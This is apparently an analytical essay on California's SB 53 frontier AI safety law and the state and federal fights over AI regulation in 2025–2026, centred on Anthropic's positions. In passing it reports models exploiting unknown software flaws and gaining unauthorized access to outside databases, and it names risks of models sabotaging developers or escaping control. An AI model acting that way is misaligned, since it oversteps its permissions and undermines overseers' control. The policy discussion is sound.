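*Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (Nextgov, 2025) reports that Clark had written on X that AI was a "real and mysterious creature", powerful and unpredictable. On 14 October, two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has bent its regulator to its own interests, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening lawmakers into rules that would hurt smaller companies.

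The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which listed the company's federal contracts and its points of agreement with the administration. On SB 53, Amodei repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard but could not wait for Congress. He said the bill exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had backed this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. Tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, he wrote, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

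Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since smaller frontier developers still have the lighter duties. But he was right on the main point, because the full duties fall on very few companies. The San Francisco Public Press named five in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that there were five to eight, including Microsoft.

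Anthropic is on both lists, and it is much smaller than Google or Meta. Writing a safety framework costs roughly the same whatever a company's revenue, so complying takes a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than of theirs. This counts against the idea that the law was a way to handicap rivals. However, Anthropic did have less new work to do than rivals that published less, and a young competitor would take on the full duties when its revenue passed $500 million, just as it was becoming a threat. But by then the cost of complying would be minor.

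The claim about a state regulatory frenzy is even weaker. Perault and Ramaswamy counted more than 100 AI laws enacted by states in 2024, and none was a frontier safety law of the kind Anthropic was promoting.

There is better evidence for capture in the usual sense, where companies get rules softened for their own benefit, though it doesn't implicate Anthropic specifically. Somebody persuaded the legislature to drop the audits and narrow the whistleblower protections. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, but his office would not say who had asked for which change. Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, but nothing public shows that Anthropic asked for the cuts, and its endorsement had called for stronger rules on several points. If Anthropic did ask for them,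 it was making SB 53 lighter, the opposite of what Sacks accused it of.

Sacks was still criticizing Amodei in August 2026, saying he wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). By then Anthropic was no longer the only large developer asking for state rules, as OpenAI asked California for more regulation that same month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

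## The federal question after the signing, October 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025, President Trump also complained about a patchwork of state laws, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. In December he signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF (2026)). The White House wanted to remove state laws like California's, which Clark had wanted Congress to learn from.

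A draft of Trump's executive order on AI leaked in November. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, it called SB 53 "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and said the law was based on speculation. It also blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", which is nearly what Sacks had said about Anthropic a month earlier. The signed order dropped the reference to SB 53 and used a Colorado law as its example. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

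An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force would have needed a constitutional argument against SB 53, and the one based on the Commerce Clause looks weak. Republicans in Congress also tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, so SB 53 took effect on schedule.

On 19 December 2025, about a week after the order, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 would require from January. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that sabotage their developer or escape its control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This lets the company promise more than the law requires, but California may not be able to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary policy. When it announced the framework, Anthropic again asked Congress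 for a national transparency standard like the one it had proposed in July.

### How far other states copied California

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. The final law resembles SB 53 more than its sponsors' original bill, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's maximum, and more for later ones. Neither law requires independent audits.

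Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The California legislature had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. The politics had also become more contentious. In April, Fortune's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) reported that the two companies had taken opposite sides on bills about liability for AI catastrophes.

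In a December 2026 post on X, translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Amodei wrote that SB 53's passage had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claimed a key role for Anthropic in the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. Amodei has an interest in crediting Anthropic and the bill it supported, but his account is consistent with the order of events.

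California returned to the question of independent assessment in September 2026 with two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, which both Anthropic and OpenAI backed. In Massachusetts, a state Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

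The Massachusetts proposal is a better test of Anthropic than SB 53 was, because three outside assessments a year would be a real burden and competitors objected to it. But Anthropic had already begun hosting outside evaluators voluntarily, so the proposal would probably burden it less than it would a company that had never hosted any.

State laws so far form a mild patchwork, since a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Its analysis ended in June 2026, just before Illinois signed its audit requirement into law.

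Audit requirements could create real conflict between states. One outside assessment might satisfy Illinois and count towards the Massachusetts requirement, but only if both states accept the same evaluator and scope. If each state set its own rules for who counts as independent and what they must examine, a developer could have to pay for several audits of the same model. That would be a good reason for a common federal standard, at least for evaluators.

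### What Congress took from SB 53

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the federal proposal closest to SB 53, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support the bill.

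Much of the draft would apply rules like SB 53's nationwide. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes published safety frameworks, the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. As under SB 53, the frameworks would have to cover theft of model weights and risks from internal use.

The draft would also require audits, which SB 53 does not. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would audit developers. Developers would report incidents to the same federal centre. Roll Call put the maximum penalty at $1 million per day, which would make it expensive to leave a breach uncorrected, while the Washington Examiner put it at $1 million per violation.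 Some in industry objected that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets.

In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks, while the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Roll Call noted that the bill itself does not distinguish between the two. In practice, federal duties would replace those in SB 53, although state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties.

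Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill turned the current floor on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. The draft might well have met Newsom's condition of protections at least as strong as California's on the day it passed, because it kept most of SB 53 and added audits. The drawback would come later, because for three years states could not respond to new risks in how companies develop models. Anthropic had itself argued in 2025 that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

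Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. The act would still preempt SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

A Senate draft took much less from California. Majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge that in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized these terms in September from a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety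 tests.

The draft shares SB 53's concern with catastrophic risk, but its duty of care and power to block are closer to SB 1047. It would also override state AI laws. We can't judge whether that would be a good trade for California without the text, because a broad duty with a weak enforcer could protect people less than a narrow one that the state enforces.

Sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. Anthropic might have objected to weak provisions or to strong ones, so the report is better evidence of its influence than of its aims. In early December 2026 there was still no federal frontier safety law, and Amodei expected the next few months to be intense for AI legislation.

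### Anthropic's terms in June 2026

Six days after the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals mainly for the federal government. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" because the risks had become concrete, above all in cybersecurity. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers.

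Anthropic proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire a qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of it. It also proposed that the government have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. The company did not commit to a method, but offered options ranging from fines to restrictions on models already in use. It suggested several safeguards against abuse, one of which would require the government to go to court.

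The framework keeps SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its 15-day deadline for incidents. It also restores several things that the California legislature had cut in 2025:

- outside evaluation of developers
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- a duty to report stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt

The framework's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's, which addresses Anthropic's earlier concern that powerful models might fall below California's threshold. But the framework would cover only developers that also meet a revenue or spending test, so smaller ones would be exempt from even the light duties they have under SB 53.

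This went beyond transparency, but it was less of a change in Anthropic's position than it might seem. In 2024 Anthropic had already told Newsom that publishing safety plans was not enough of an incentive. It accepted a disclosure law in 2025 and then returned, in more detail, to the view that somebody outside the company must be able to impose consequences.

The framework also sets a condition for preemption, which Clark's statement had not done. Congress should not preempt state law without a "rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's proposal. Even then, federal law should displace state law only in specific areas such as catastrophic-risk testing, evaluator licensing and closely related reporting, and courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states. Compliance should not give a company immunity from lawsuits. Reuters' *Anthropic urges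 US not to block state AI laws* (2026) led with this condition because Trump was pressing Congress to override state rules.

Two days later, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a model without any of this. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had warned about this kind of arbitrary power in its framework.

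### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Those first three subjects cover most of SB 53. The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which the FRONTIER Act would not do, according to Hashim.

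The draft's federal regime, which was supposed to justify preempting state safety laws, had weak points. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in its own framework and suggested licences, ratings and random assignment as remedies. Nat Purser of AVERI criticized the draft as too rigid, arguing that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

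To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic took these figures from SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must write about. The draft federal bill used them to determine when the government could act, a purpose they were not designed for. A high threshold does limited harm in a disclosure law, because the worst result is that a company leaves a smaller risk out of its report. In a law on blocking models, it would mean that a model likely to kill 40 people stayed on the market unless some other law applied.

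Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He argued that the draft would therefore probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim thought the company was protecting itself after suffering from a capricious government.

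Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who had criticized the draft from the start, reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the company wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He still thought common federal rules made sense for disclosure and incident reporting, the core of SB 53. He defended the courts' role in guarding against abuse but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. Mowshowitz answered that in an emergency the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards.

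In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for Anthropic's mistakes in making the text look like a complete bill and drafting its preemption clause too broadly. He wrote that he had not read the text because the company saw it as only one part of a longer process, a quick attempt to put the June framework into legal language after requests from congressional offices. But a company that circulates bill text in Congress has to expect that someone might use it.

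Amodei also argued that agencies that can freely block products often become lax, because nobody makes them follow a disciplined process, while those that must justify themselves in court tend to be more rigorous. This is a reasonable argument for judicial review, and Anthropic's experience in June makes it more persuasive. But it isn't a reason for the court to weigh the harms on only one side, or for evaluators to certify themselves.

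### From a ceiling to a floor

By then Anthropic had tightened its terms again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, employee-like access for evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors, and powers to slow frontier development when safety requires it. On preemption, he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), who had attacked the October draft, quoted the passage and agreed with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

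Anthropic's condition for accepting preemption changed in the states' favour. In 2025 it argued against preemption without a federal replacement. In June 2026 it said the replacement had to be rigorous and the preemption narrow. By the end of the year it wanted most state powers to survive even a strong federal law. The October draft doesn't fit this sequence, and Anthropic distanced itself from it only after the leak. The words "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for another dispute about which state laws would be preempted.

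A federal floor is hard to reconcile with Clark's wish to avoid a patchwork, because each state could add different requirements to it. Anthropic seems to have decided to accept some variation rather than risk a weak national law that no state could improve. That choice is sensible if Congress is slow, which is the reasonable assumption after the events of 2025 and 2026.

Amodei's December post also gives his account of why SB 53 was so modest. He wrote that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill, but that the bill's authors had to compromise until at least one large AI company besides Anthropic was neutral. That is consistent with the absence of OpenAI, Meta and Google from the official list of opponents. He added that Anthropic had made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a start. The company's requests for improvements in its September 2025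 endorsement support this more than Clark's remarks on the day of the signing do.

### SB 53's first year

The public can see little of how SB 53 has worked, since the state's first anonymised account of incidents is not due until 2027. The published frameworks are easier to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and read the framework differently, a defence that developers can use when a framework's wording is vague.

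The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026. They called SB 53 "a critical first step" and credited it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. They noted that previously hypothetical risks were now documented, since models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They see the law's main value as the evidence it can produce for later policy, including federal policy.

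Much of that value depends on decisions California still has to make, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. The study recommended a stronger system of outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. It also urged the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI.

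The study is a useful guide to implementation, but its writers are not detached judges of the law. Singer and Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 report behind SB 53. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, though he did his part of the study while at Carnegie. Michael Chen, another writer, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, is now at OpenAI.
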